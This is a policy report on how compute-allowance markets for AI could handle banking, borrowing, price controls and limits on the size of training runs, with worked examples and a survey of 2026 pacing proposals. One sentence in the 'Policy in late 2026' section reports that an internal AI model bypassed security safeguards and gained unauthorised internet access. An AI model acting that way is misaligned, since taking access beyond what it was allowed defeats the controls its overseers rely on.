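# Banking, borrowing and price controls in markets for AI compute allowances

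## What compute allowances are and why unused ones matter

A compute allowance is a tradeable right to use a stated amount of computation for AI in a given period. A regulator that wanted to limit AI computing could issue a fixed number of allowances, require every large developer to hold enough to cover its use, and let developers buy and sell them. Governments already run such markets, called emissions trading or cap-and-trade, for carbon dioxide and other pollutants, but no government runs one for compute.

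Pollution markets differ in whether firms lose their unused allowances at the end of the year or can keep them. Some also let firms use future years' allowances early, or buy extra ones from the regulator at a set price. For compute, these rules could determine whether the cap works at all, because a developer that saved allowances for several years might use them together on one training run far larger than a single year's allocation would permit.

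### Two developers under a cap

Compute is the computation that goes into training or running AI systems. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. Training takes an enormous amount of compute over a fairly short time, usually on one supercomputer. Answering users' questions afterwards, called inference, takes little compute per question but goes on continuously. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimate that training the most advanced models takes close to 10²⁷ FLOP, and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses roughly the same amount every year to answer some 2.5 billion prompts a day.

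Compute appeals to regulators because they can see and count it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas AI chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers and fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

Suppose a regulator sets one allowance equal to 10²⁵ FLOP and issues 200 for the year. The cap, meaning the total allowances for the period, is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, are the only firms large enough to fall under the rule.

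The regulator can auction allowances or give them away. Many carbon markets give them away at least in part so that companies do not move to places with laxer rules. Bornstein and Bedi describe two common formulas for free allocation. Grandfathering gives each company a fraction of its past use, A = γH, where H is past use and γ is between 0 and 1. If Alder and Birch each used 125 allowances' worth of compute in the base year and γ is 0.8, each receives 100. Benchmarking gives each company as many allowances as an efficient producer would need to make that company's current output. This would be awkward for AI because a developer that served more customers would receive more allowances, so the total would grow with the industry unless the regulator fixed it separately.

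Alder plans to use 140 allowances and Birch only 60. At a price of $2 million each, Alder gains by buying 40 and Birch gains by selling them. Total use stays at 200, and the compute goes to the firm that values it more. At the end of the compliance period, which is a year in this example, each firm hands in allowances matching its use, 140 from Alder and 60 from Birch. The regulator cancels them and imposes a heavy fine on any firm that hands in too few.

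*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, so this arithmetic depends on what counts as use. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If only the final pre-training run counted, Alder could run all its experiments without handing in any allowances.

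### Keeping, borrowing and buying extra allowances

Banking means keeping unused allowances for a later period, and the stock that firms keep is called the bank. If Birch keeps its 40 spare allowances instead of selling them, and Alder uses only its own 100, the two firms use 160 in the first year. In the second year they can use 240, which is a fifth more than that year's cap, but the two-year total is 400 whether Birch banks its spare allowances or sells them.

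Borrowing means using a future period's allowances now. Alder might use 150 this year by drawing 50 from next year's allocation, which would leave it 50 for next year. Alder might never repay the debt, because it could go out of business first or persuade the government to forgive it. The model it trained using the borrowed allowances would exist from the first year on, whether or not Alder repaid.

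A price ceiling is a price at which the regulator sells extra allowances. The ceiling is hard if sales are unlimited and soft if the extra allowances come from a limited reserve. Under a soft ceiling, the price can rise further once the reserve runs out. Bornstein and Bedi describe cap-and-trade as a system in which nobody can create new allowances, but a hard ceiling lets the regulator create them. With a ceiling of $5 million per allowance, another 10²⁷ FLOP would cost a developer $500 million. That is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Bornstein and Bedi estimate a company must spend on chips to compete with the leaders.

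A price floor is the lowest price at which the regulator will sell allowances. When bids at an auction fall below it, the regulator keeps the unsold allowances and supply shrinks. The floor has little effect in a market where the regulator gives every allowance away.

A market stability reserve withholds allowances from auction when the bank is large and releases them when it is small. It acts on allowances that the regulator hasn't sold yet, so a firm that has already built up a stock keeps it.

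### Why firms save

A firm with a spare allowance can sell it today and earn interest on the money, or keep it and sell or use it later. Write p₁ for today's price, p₂ for the price that firms expect a year from now, and r for the interest rate. Keeping the allowance pays whenever

p₂ > (1 + r) p₁,

that is, whenever firms expect the price to rise faster than the interest rate. This is a version of Harold Hotelling's rule for mines and oil wells, whose owners face the same choice between selling now and leaving the stuff in the ground.

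Suppose that, with no banking, an allowance sells for $2 million this year, everyone expects it to sell for $4.3 million next year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If Birch sells an allowance now and invests the money, it will have $2.2 million next year, so it would do better to wait and sell then. But as firms bank allowances, this year's price rises because fewer are for sale, and next year's expected price falls because more will be. If each banked allowance moves each price by $50,000, then after 20 are banked the prices are $3 million and $3.3 million. Next year's price is then 10 per cent higher, the same as the interest rate, so no firm gains by banking another.

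The firms gave up compute worth $2 million to $3 million for each of the 20 allowances they banked this year, about $50 million in all. Next year the same allowances will buy compute worth $3.3 million to $4.3 million each, or $76 million in total, which is about $69 million in today's money. Banking therefore cuts the cost of the cap by about $19 million without changing total use. The standard economic case for banking is that a cap costs firms less when they can choose when to use their allowances. Firms also keep a few allowances as insurance against a fine, even when they expect no profit from waiting.

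If firms expect the price of allowances to rise more slowly than the interest rate, they would rather use them now. The stock of saved allowances shrinks towards zero, and firms would borrow if the rules let them.

Developers under a fixed compute cap would probably have strong reasons to save allowances. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If demand for allowances grew at close to that rate while supply stayed constant, prices would rise steeply. The article also cites estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. On that estimate, an allowance saved for eighteen months would support as much training as four used today. Pollution allowances have no close counterpart to this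 gain, since a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whenever a firm emits it.

Algorithmic progress could also weaken the incentive to save allowances. A developer that needs fewer FLOP for a given product may need fewer allowances, which would hold the price down. Firms also won't save much if they suspect that the regulator will one day cancel banked allowances. No one knows how large the bank would grow under a real compute cap, but it would be rash to design a cap on the assumption that the bank would stay small.

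### Harm that adds up and harm that peaks

The economic case for banking is based on firms' costs and leaves out the damage that the cap is meant to prevent. Banking leaves that damage unchanged only if it doesn't depend on when the compute is used.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that warming depends on roughly the total people have emitted, so a tonne emitted this year does about the same harm as one emitted three years later. If anything, saving allowances helps a little, because it delays the warming. A regulator who has fixed the total can therefore let firms decide when to emit.

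Summer smog, by contrast, clears within days. Its main ingredient, ground-level ozone, forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapours. People fall ill from the air they breathe on a particular hot afternoon, so a power company's low emissions in spring do not protect them in August. Hot days are also when households run their air conditioners and power stations burn the most fuel, which gives firms reason to use their saved allowances when the pollution does the most harm. Regulators ruled out banking in one American smog market and limited it in another.

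The effect of shifting use between years depends on how use causes harm. Suppose use would be 200 in each of two years, but firms shift 40 from the first year to the second, making it 160 and 240. If harm depends on total use, it doesn't change, because the total is still 400. If harm in each year grows with the square of that year's use, it rises only 4 per cent, from 80,000 units to 83,200. But if use does little harm below 220 a year and is disastrous above it, the shift causes a disaster even though total use is the same.

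Training an AI model looks more like smog than like carbon dioxide, because what a model can do depends on how much compute went into that model. Five runs of 10²⁷ FLOP use the same total compute as one run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's measured errors, predict a better model from the single large run. Some abilities also seem to appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic during the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. The article responds that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, such as whether a sum is right or a car crashes. Even if the critics are right, the larger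 run yields the more capable model, which is nearly enough to justify watching peaks.

Compute use can do longer-lasting harm than smog, which blows away, because a developer can keep a trained model, copy it and run it for years. A single year of very high use could therefore do lasting harm even if use were low in every other year.

Compute use also has a cumulative effect. Sastry and colleagues note that compute arguably drives algorithmic progress, because it lets researchers try more designs. Years of modest experiments add up to better methods, which make every later run more effective. A cap that prevented peaks in compute use would not stop this slower progress.

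### Four purposes for a compute cap

How much unused allowances matter depends on what the cap is for. The published arguments for limiting AI contain at least four different aims, and people who all call for a "cap" may have different ones in mind.

Limiting energy use is the aim closest to that of existing carbon markets. Bornstein and Bedi want a cap-and-trade system for AI mainly to reward efficiency, so as to cut emissions and give academics and small companies a better chance. They estimate that answering ChatGPT's users takes about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day and causes around 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. When compute is used hardly matters for limiting total energy use. If chips keep getting more efficient, postponing a computation will even reduce the electricity it takes. Timing does matter for the local grid, which has to meet demand hour by hour, but annual allowances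 are poorly suited to that problem with or without banking.

Timing is central to a cap meant to slow the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time. Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly limit on the production of AI chips, which would bound the compute available at any moment and slow its growth, possibly giving safety research time to catch up. Their "compute quota" applies to hardware, so it is closer to a system of hardware permits (tradeable rights to build or own computing hardware) than to one of allowances. They acknowledge that compute would become more expensive, above all for those who can barely afford it now, and that chipmakers would probably fight the rule. They also warn that firms would invest less in factories that take years to build, so the supply might not recover quickly if the government later lifted the limit.

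Banking under such a cap would help at first, because the frontier would move more slowly than the cap required while developers saved compute, but it would hurt later, when they used their savings and the frontier moved faster. That trade-off is defensible if the early years are the valuable ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lends this some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided that researchers spent them on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. But the burst of saved compute would then arrive at the critical stage, when it would be most dangerous for developers and regulators to fall behind.

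A limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to a particular use avoids the difficulty. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move most of their compute from research on new capabilities to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. A company that used 10 per cent one month would have no leftover 5 per cent to carry forward unless a rule created one.

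An annual cap is a poor way to limit the most capable model. Even without banking, Alder could buy all 200 allowances and put 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP into one model. Banking raises the upper bound for one model from one year's cap to one year's cap plus all the banked allowances. A holding limit, the maximum number of allowances that one firm and its affiliates may hold, would help. A per-run limit, the maximum compute that may go into one model regardless of how many allowances its developer holds, would limit the danger directly. If a per-run limit were firmly enforced, the number of saved allowances would matter much less.

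Better algorithms would also weaken a per-run limit. If they are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, a regulator would have to cut the limit to one-sixteenth of its original level over three years to hold capability constant. Compute adjusted to count algorithmic gains as extra FLOP is called effective compute. Difficulties like this help explain the interest in measuring models by what they can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge a simple version of the idea good but inferior to other ways of slowing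 down, partly because developers could game the measure.

The remaining aim is to keep rivals level. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Amodei's comparison with Cold War treaties, which capped missile numbers and so limited the possible destruction while each side kept its deterrent. Banking can upset this balance. If two countries or companies receive identical yearly allowances but one saves half of its own for three years, it can then suddenly use far more compute than the other. The balance might hold if both had saved and each could see the other's account. A missile ceiling also limits what a country has at any one time, whereas an annual allowance limits what it uses in a year, so bankable allowances fit the analogy badly and a limit on holdings fits it better.

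### Policy in late 2026

Calls to slow AI development began coming from inside the industry this year. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which the signatories said the world lacked. In September, Amodei published an essay proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among democracies and then coordination with authoritarian states. He specified that pacing does not mean halting model training. ABC News reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported a slowdown and that President Trump pushed back.

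Some AI developers have already delayed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic said it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model for research on more capable successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

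Voluntary delays of this sort show what a banking rule would do in practice. If a compute cap with banking had been in force, Anthropic could have carried its unused allowances into the new year and trained a larger model with them. It would have lost less by delaying, and a company might be more willing to stop for safety if it would lose nothing by doing so. Banking would also have let Anthropic later make up some of the progress it had given up. Without banking, it would have had to use its allowances before the year ended, sell them or lose them.

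The legislative proposals are at an early stage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts pacing methods into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress itself. Leicht expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, but complains that nobody knows how it would work. In 2026, researchers also proposed market designs for compute, but no tradeable compute cap is in force anywhere. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold above which developers take on extra duties, but it does not limit how large a model they can train.

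## Proposals for compute markets and their rules on unused allowances

Few of the people who proposed limits on AI compute in 2025 and 2026 said what should happen when a developer uses less than its limit. Bornstein and Bedi, who did, proposed a cap-and-trade system in which a company may keep spare allowances for future years, and they set no maximum or expiry date. But their market covers only inference, so training would require no allowances. The proposals that restrict training either leave open what happens to unused compute or limit compute in a way that gives developers nothing to save.

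### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi leave training out of their proposal. They fear that a blanket cap on FLOP would be harsh and hold back research, and they argue that inference brings in most of the revenue at companies such as OpenAI and causes a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. Only companies above a FLOP threshold would have to take part.

Their allowances are in units of electrical power, such as one megawatt, and the regulator gives them away by a benchmarking formula:

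A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure by the FLOP it uses. B is the benchmark, the power that an efficient company needs per FLOP. C is an assistance factor that the regulator uses to adjust individual awards, for example after a violation in the previous year. A company that needs E watts per FLOP can run F = A/E FLOP.

Suppose the benchmark is one megawatt for each unit of 10²⁵ FLOP a year, and C is 1. Alder ran 100 units of inference and receives 100 allowances. Its chips need 1.25 megawatts per unit, so it must buy 25 more allowances to keep running 100 units. Birch ran 60 units and receives 60 allowances. Its chips need only 0.8 megawatts per unit, so it uses 48 allowances and has 12 to sell or keep.

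The awards grow with the companies' output, and averaging output over two years, as Bornstein and Bedi say the European Union does, would only delay the increase. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as chips improve, and the total FLOP to fall with it. But F equals O × C × B/E, so if B and E fall together, companies may run as many FLOP as before while using less electricity. The regulator would have to keep cutting C to hold the total down. The formula has much the same weakness that Bornstein and Bedi point out in credit programmes, which reward companies for beating a baseline and let total emissions rise as an economy grows.

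### What the proof leaves out

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies under their system would use fewer FLOP. They imagine a company that chooses its annual FLOP, x, to maximise

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax.

The first term stands for the model's error, which shrinks as x grows, at a rate that depends on k. The second is the cost of running the FLOP, at a per FLOP. The company adds FLOP until the benefit of one more, k/x^(k+1), has fallen to a. That gives

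x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With a market, the company can also sell allowances for y FLOP at a price b, or buy them, in which case y is negative. It now maximises −x^(−k) − ax + by, and x + y can't exceed F. Each FLOP costs a to run, and using it also means giving up the b that its allowance would have fetched. The company therefore stops earlier, at

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

This is smaller for any price above zero. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, use falls from 1 unit to half a unit.

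The algebra is correct, but the answer does not depend on F, so a company with twice the allocation uses the same amount of compute and sells more allowances. That would be unremarkable if the price depended on how many allowances the regulator issued, but Bornstein and Bedi choose the price, either as a constant or as the square root of a. The reduction in their model therefore comes entirely from the price they assume, not from the cap.

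In a real market, the price would move until companies wanted as many allowances as existed. Suppose all the companies are identical and each receives allowances for 0.8 units. At a price of 3, each wants to use 0.5 and sell 0.3, so there are no buyers. The price falls to about 0.56, and each company uses its full 0.8. If the regulator had issued each company allowances for 1 unit or more, the price would be zero and the system would not reduce compute use.

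The same gap affects their finding that the market can leave a company better off. At a price of 3, a company allocated more than two-thirds of a unit gains by selling, but the model has no buyers. At the price that clears the market, the identical companies with 0.8 units each are slightly worse off than with no cap.

The proof also treats F as fixed, although the formula makes it depend on past use. Suppose a company runs at benchmark efficiency, so each FLOP it uses this year earns it an allowance for one FLOP next year. If the price is 3 in both years and the interest rate is 10 per cent, next year's allowance is worth about 2.73 today, so the net cost of using one now is only 0.27. The company then cuts its use by 11 per cent, not the 50 per cent that the theorem predicts. A regulator could avoid this by basing allocations on a past year that companies can no longer influence, or by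 auctioning the allowances.

### Saving an allowance for a second year

Bornstein and Bedi leave banking out of their proof because they analyse a single year. Adding a second year shows why the price can't be set outside the model. If the price stayed at 3, no company would bank allowances, and if companies expected it to rise faster than the interest rate, each would want to bank as many as it could get.

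In this example, supply and demand set the price. The companies are again identical, with k = 1 and a = 1, and each receives allowances for 0.6 units a year. In the second year, customers care four times as much about errors, so the first term of the utility function becomes −4/x. The example leaves out interest to keep the numbers simple.

| | Use in year 1 | Use in year 2 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Utility over both years |
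|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without banking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 10.1 | −9.5 |
| With banking | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.25 | 5.25 | −8.7 |

Without banking, an allowance is worth more than five times as much in the second year as in the first. When banking is allowed, companies save allowances until the price is the same in both years, which happens when each company has banked 0.2 units.

Bornstein and Bedi's theorem holds in this example. Without a market, the companies would have used 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the second, so they use less in both years with one. But their use in the second year is a third above the allowances issued for that year.

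Because the allowances are in megawatts, a saved allowance also supports more computation as chips improve. If the power needed per FLOP halved between the two years, the allowances that covered 0.2 units in the first year would cover 0.4 in the second, with the same electricity. This hardly matters if the cap is meant to limit energy use, but if it is meant to limit computation, the bank has in effect doubled.

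### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes permits for training in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would hold tradeable permits in units of compute.

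The number of permits a run needs would depend on a risk multiplier informed by independent safety evaluations. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for each unit of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules. Christoph aims to make compliance cheaper than evasion without policing every run as it happens.

With the multiplier, the regulator no longer controls total FLOP. Suppose a permit covers 10²⁵ FLOP at a multiplier of 1, and the regulator issues 200. If developers with a multiplier of 2 buy them all, they can train with 10²⁷ FLOP. If developers with a multiplier of 0.5 buy them all, they can use four times as much. Letting the total vary this way is reasonable if the multipliers measure danger well, and Christoph accepts that compute isn't the same as harm.

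Risk weighting also partly answers an objection to trading compute at all. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, doubts that cap-and-trade suits AI, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while a FLOP of frontier research and a FLOP at a startup are not interchangeable. The developers willing to pay most may also take the greatest risks. With a multiplier, a dangerous run requires more permits, although a rich developer could still buy them.

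Christoph does not mention banking. The cap covers "a given period", but permits could either expire when that period ends or last indefinitely. If they last, the regulator has to decide what a saved permit is worth after its holder's multiplier changes.

The natural choice is to apply the multiplier in force when training starts to saved permits, since the danger comes from that run. If Alder has saved 200 permits and its multiplier is 2, they cover 10²⁷ FLOP. A good evaluation that lowered the multiplier to 1 would double that to 2 × 10²⁷, and a bad one that raised it to 4 would halve it to 5 × 10²⁶. Alder therefore has a strong reason to improve its safeguards before it trains, but if it expects a bad evaluation, it has an equally strong reason to start the run first. If evaluators lowered multipliers across the industry, saved permits would suddenly cover more compute, even though the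 regulator had issued no new ones.

The alternative is to fix the multiplier when a developer acquires the permit. That would protect developers who save permits from later changes, but it would also let a developer whose safeguards had deteriorated keep training at its old, favourable rate. Trading would make this worse if permits kept their first owner's multiplier, because careless developers would buy permits from careful ones.

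Evaluators would judge a developer mostly on models it had already built. A run that used several years of permits could produce a far more capable model, and a low multiplier earned on smaller models would be weak evidence that the larger one was safe. The multiplier could rise with the size of the run, so that doubling the compute required more than twice the permits. Banking would then be a less effective way to support a very large run, though a developer with enough permits could still do it.

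### Limits on the share of compute

Larsen and Dean propose limiting only the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, without permits or trading. A company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) and convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Any work that improves capabilities would count towards the limit, even if it also improved safety. This covers training, experiments and generating training data, including when the company uses its own models internally to do them. In their example, the capabilities share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent.

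Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish these figures every two weeks, covering the previous two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a partial precedent, since it includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

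A limit of this kind leaves no unused allowance to save because it compares two quantities from the same fortnight. If capabilities research uses less than its share, the remaining chip time has gone to customers or safety work, or has gone unused.

If a 15 per cent limit were averaged over a year rather than applied to each fortnight, the company could serve customers for ten months and then use every chip for capabilities research for about 55 days (15 per cent of the year). Under the fortnightly rule, it could put the same total compute into one model, but training would take all year, giving auditors and the public much longer to notice and react.

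A different weakness of a share limit is that it rises with a company's total compute. A developer that doubles its stock of chips is allowed to do twice as much capabilities research. If idle chips count towards the total, it could raise its limit by buying chips and leaving them switched off. Under a 15% limit, a company with 100 units of compute may use 15 for capabilities research, and adding 20 idle units would raise that to 18.

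An absolute limit avoids that problem but brings back the timing problem. felipecalerof would cap the total compute that each company spends on research and development in a year, with a progressive tax below the cap. The post has no rule for carrying unused compute into the next year, but a company could still save compute within the year by using less in spring and more in autumn. felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so a company that put its whole yearly quota into one run could make that run about ten times larger than usual. To prevent this, felipecalerof adds a per-run limit.

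### Minimum shares and monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared shortly after the employees' statement in July, suggests that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities. A 100 per cent minimum for customers would amount to a pause, and companies would have to leave idle any compute that customers didn't use.

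The AI Futures Project concedes that most of the extra time from a constant share comes while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when going too fast is riskier and AIs can help with safety research. Carrying unused capabilities compute forward would make this worse by moving capabilities research from the early period to the later one.

The case for carry-over is stronger for the safety minimum. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities, safety and customers. Under the model's baseline assumptions, if the extra safety compute comes from customers, it is better to spend more of it early. Doing so cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in a pessimistic case and from 25 to 14 per cent in a milder one. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but they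 suggest that a company that exceeded its safety minimum early could reasonably get credit for the excess later, provided the compute freed by the credit went to customers and not to capabilities.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best of its options is to limit risk itself, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk every month. In its example, three companies can each incur a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month on average if the total chance of an AI takeover is to stay at about 40 per cent. Since the early months would probably be safer than the later ones, the Project would set the monthly maximum above that average. A company that ran at the maximum every month would then exceed the intended total. A cumulative budget would hold the total down, but it would also let a company save unused risk from safer months and take one very large risk. The Project does not say whether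 a company could carry unused risk forward, and it is hard to see why a regulator would allow it.

### Data, software and idle chips

Developers under a compute limit can stockpile other resources even if they have no allowances to save. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause companies might generate training data early and keep it for later. It also worries about "dry tinder", the large amount of compute that an international agreement would keep away from capabilities research. If the agreement collapsed, developers could switch all of that compute to capabilities research at once.

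Better algorithms accumulate in the same way. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a rule that only delays training runs creates a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that companies have found but not yet used. Progress could then come suddenly once regulators approved the runs, and rivals might steal the improvements in the meantime. This is one reason Lifland prefers limiting all research compute to limiting training alone.

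felipecalerof adds that a growing overhang makes a limit harder to enforce, because reaching the forbidden level of capability keeps getting cheaper and more developers can afford it. A long slowdown might partly correct this by reducing demand for chips and so slowing hardware progress, but felipecalerof is unsure how strong that effect would be.

A regulator can limit or cancel saved allowances because it knows how many each company holds, but it has no comparable way to remove an overhang created by better algorithms. Banking would still add to the danger, since a developer could use better methods and several years of saved allowances in the same training run.

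### Designs with no carry-over rule

Other recent work on slowing AI development does not address unused compute. The think tank IFP defines pacing as moving resources away from dangerous kinds of automated AI research once they cross a threshold. None of its 23 recommendations to governments and companies is a compute quota. The AI 2040: Plan A scenario, as described in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), would auction hardware permits rather than allowances.

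*Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes the internal market in compute quotas through which Google allocates several hundred thousand AI chips to its teams for training. The market shows that trading compute quotas is practical on a large scale, at least inside one company. But Google built it to get the most value out of scarce chips, so it offers little evidence about a cap meant to keep total use below what the hardware allows.

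## How large a training run saved allowances could support

A developer could already make a tenfold jump in run size by pooling a single year's allowances. If it also saved half its allowances for two years beforehand, it could make a twentyfold jump. Most of the danger of a sudden, very large run therefore comes from the annual cap itself, and banking makes it somewhat worse.

### Pooling, saving, buying and borrowing

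In this example, Alder again receives 100 allowances a year, which cover 10 units of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Alder normally uses 1 unit for its largest training run and the other 9 for experiments, smaller models and serving customers.

If Alder uses all of one year's allowances on a single training run, the run can be 10 units. If it also saved half its allowances in each of the two years before, it has another 10 units and the run can be 20. Buying all 10 units that Birch receives that year brings the total to 30, and borrowing 5 from the following year brings it to 35.

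The general rule is

largest run = bank + new allowances + purchases + borrowing.

The bank is what the developer has saved when the run starts, and the new allowances are those it receives before the run ends. Anything it uses for other purposes during the run reduces the total. If Alder needs 4 units a year to keep its customers, its largest run is 31 units rather than 35. In each of the two years when it saved 5 units, it would have had only 1 left for research.

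A ceiling on banking limits only the first term, saved allowances. If Alder may carry over no more than 2 units, its largest run falls from 35 units to 27, or from 20 to 12 if it neither buys nor borrows. A ceiling of zero still leaves it 10 units from the current year. Trading weakens a ceiling that applies to each company separately. Ten companies of Alder's size could each save 2 units, and one buyer could acquire all 20 after the regulator's year-end check, unless a holding limit applied all year.

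The steps from 1 unit to 35 differ in how much they improve a model. Scaling laws tie performance to ratios of compute, so going from 1 unit to 10 improves a model roughly as much as going from 10 to 100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table converts each of Alder's options into months of growth at that pace and gives the number of chips each run would need.

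| Allowances in the run | Size in units | Equivalent frontier growth | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual largest run | 1 | – | 32,000 |
| One year's allocation | 10 | 17 months | 320,000 |
| Plus half of two earlier years | 20 | 22 months | 640,000 |
| Plus Birch's allocation | 30 | 25 months | 960,000 |
| Plus 5 borrowed units | 35 | 27 months | 1,130,000 |

Pooling one year's allowances is equivalent to 17 months of growth, and saving for two years adds only 5 more months. If the regulator abolished banking but kept the other rules, Alder's largest possible training run would shrink from 35 units to 25, a difference of less than three months of growth.

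### The share of compute in final runs

The assumption that Alder's largest run takes a tenth of its compute is close to the best public figures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6 per cent of that going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu put the share spent on final training runs at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, without which it would be about 12 per cent.

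These are shares of spending, but a cap would be set in FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, since experiments involve waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If final runs get twice as many FLOP per dollar, 10 per cent of the spending buys 18 per cent of the FLOP. A developer that put all its compute into final runs could then make them only five or six times larger, not ten.

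On the other hand, the 9.6 per cent covers several models, so the largest single run took less, and it leaves out the compute that served customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. If the cap covered both, and final runs still took about a tenth of research compute, they would take about a twentieth of the total, and the possible jump would be twentyfold.

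A buyer that collected allowances from the whole industry could make an even larger run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compare the compute used to train each year's largest model with the total for all notable models released that year. GPT-3 accounted for 46 per cent of the total in 2020 and Google's Minerva for 15 per cent in 2022, and most years fall between 10 and 50 per cent. If final runs take a tenth of the industry's research compute, the largest run takes between 1 and 5 per cent of it. A single buyer with every developer's allowances could make a run 20 to 100 times as large as the largest in a typical year. No regulator is likely to allow that much concentration, but the purchases term deserves as much attention as the bank because buying allowances could increase the size of a run so much.

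A developer's latest model is also an unreliable guide to how large a model it could train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator that tracked only released models would have missed OpenAI's growing capacity for a larger run.

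The largest training runs now use about as much compute as Alder's whole annual allocation. Epoch AI's data summary lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run, but GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. Parekh cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra, based on Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI described Astra's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A run of 35 units would be about three and a half times the size of Astra's.

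### Whether the chips would be there

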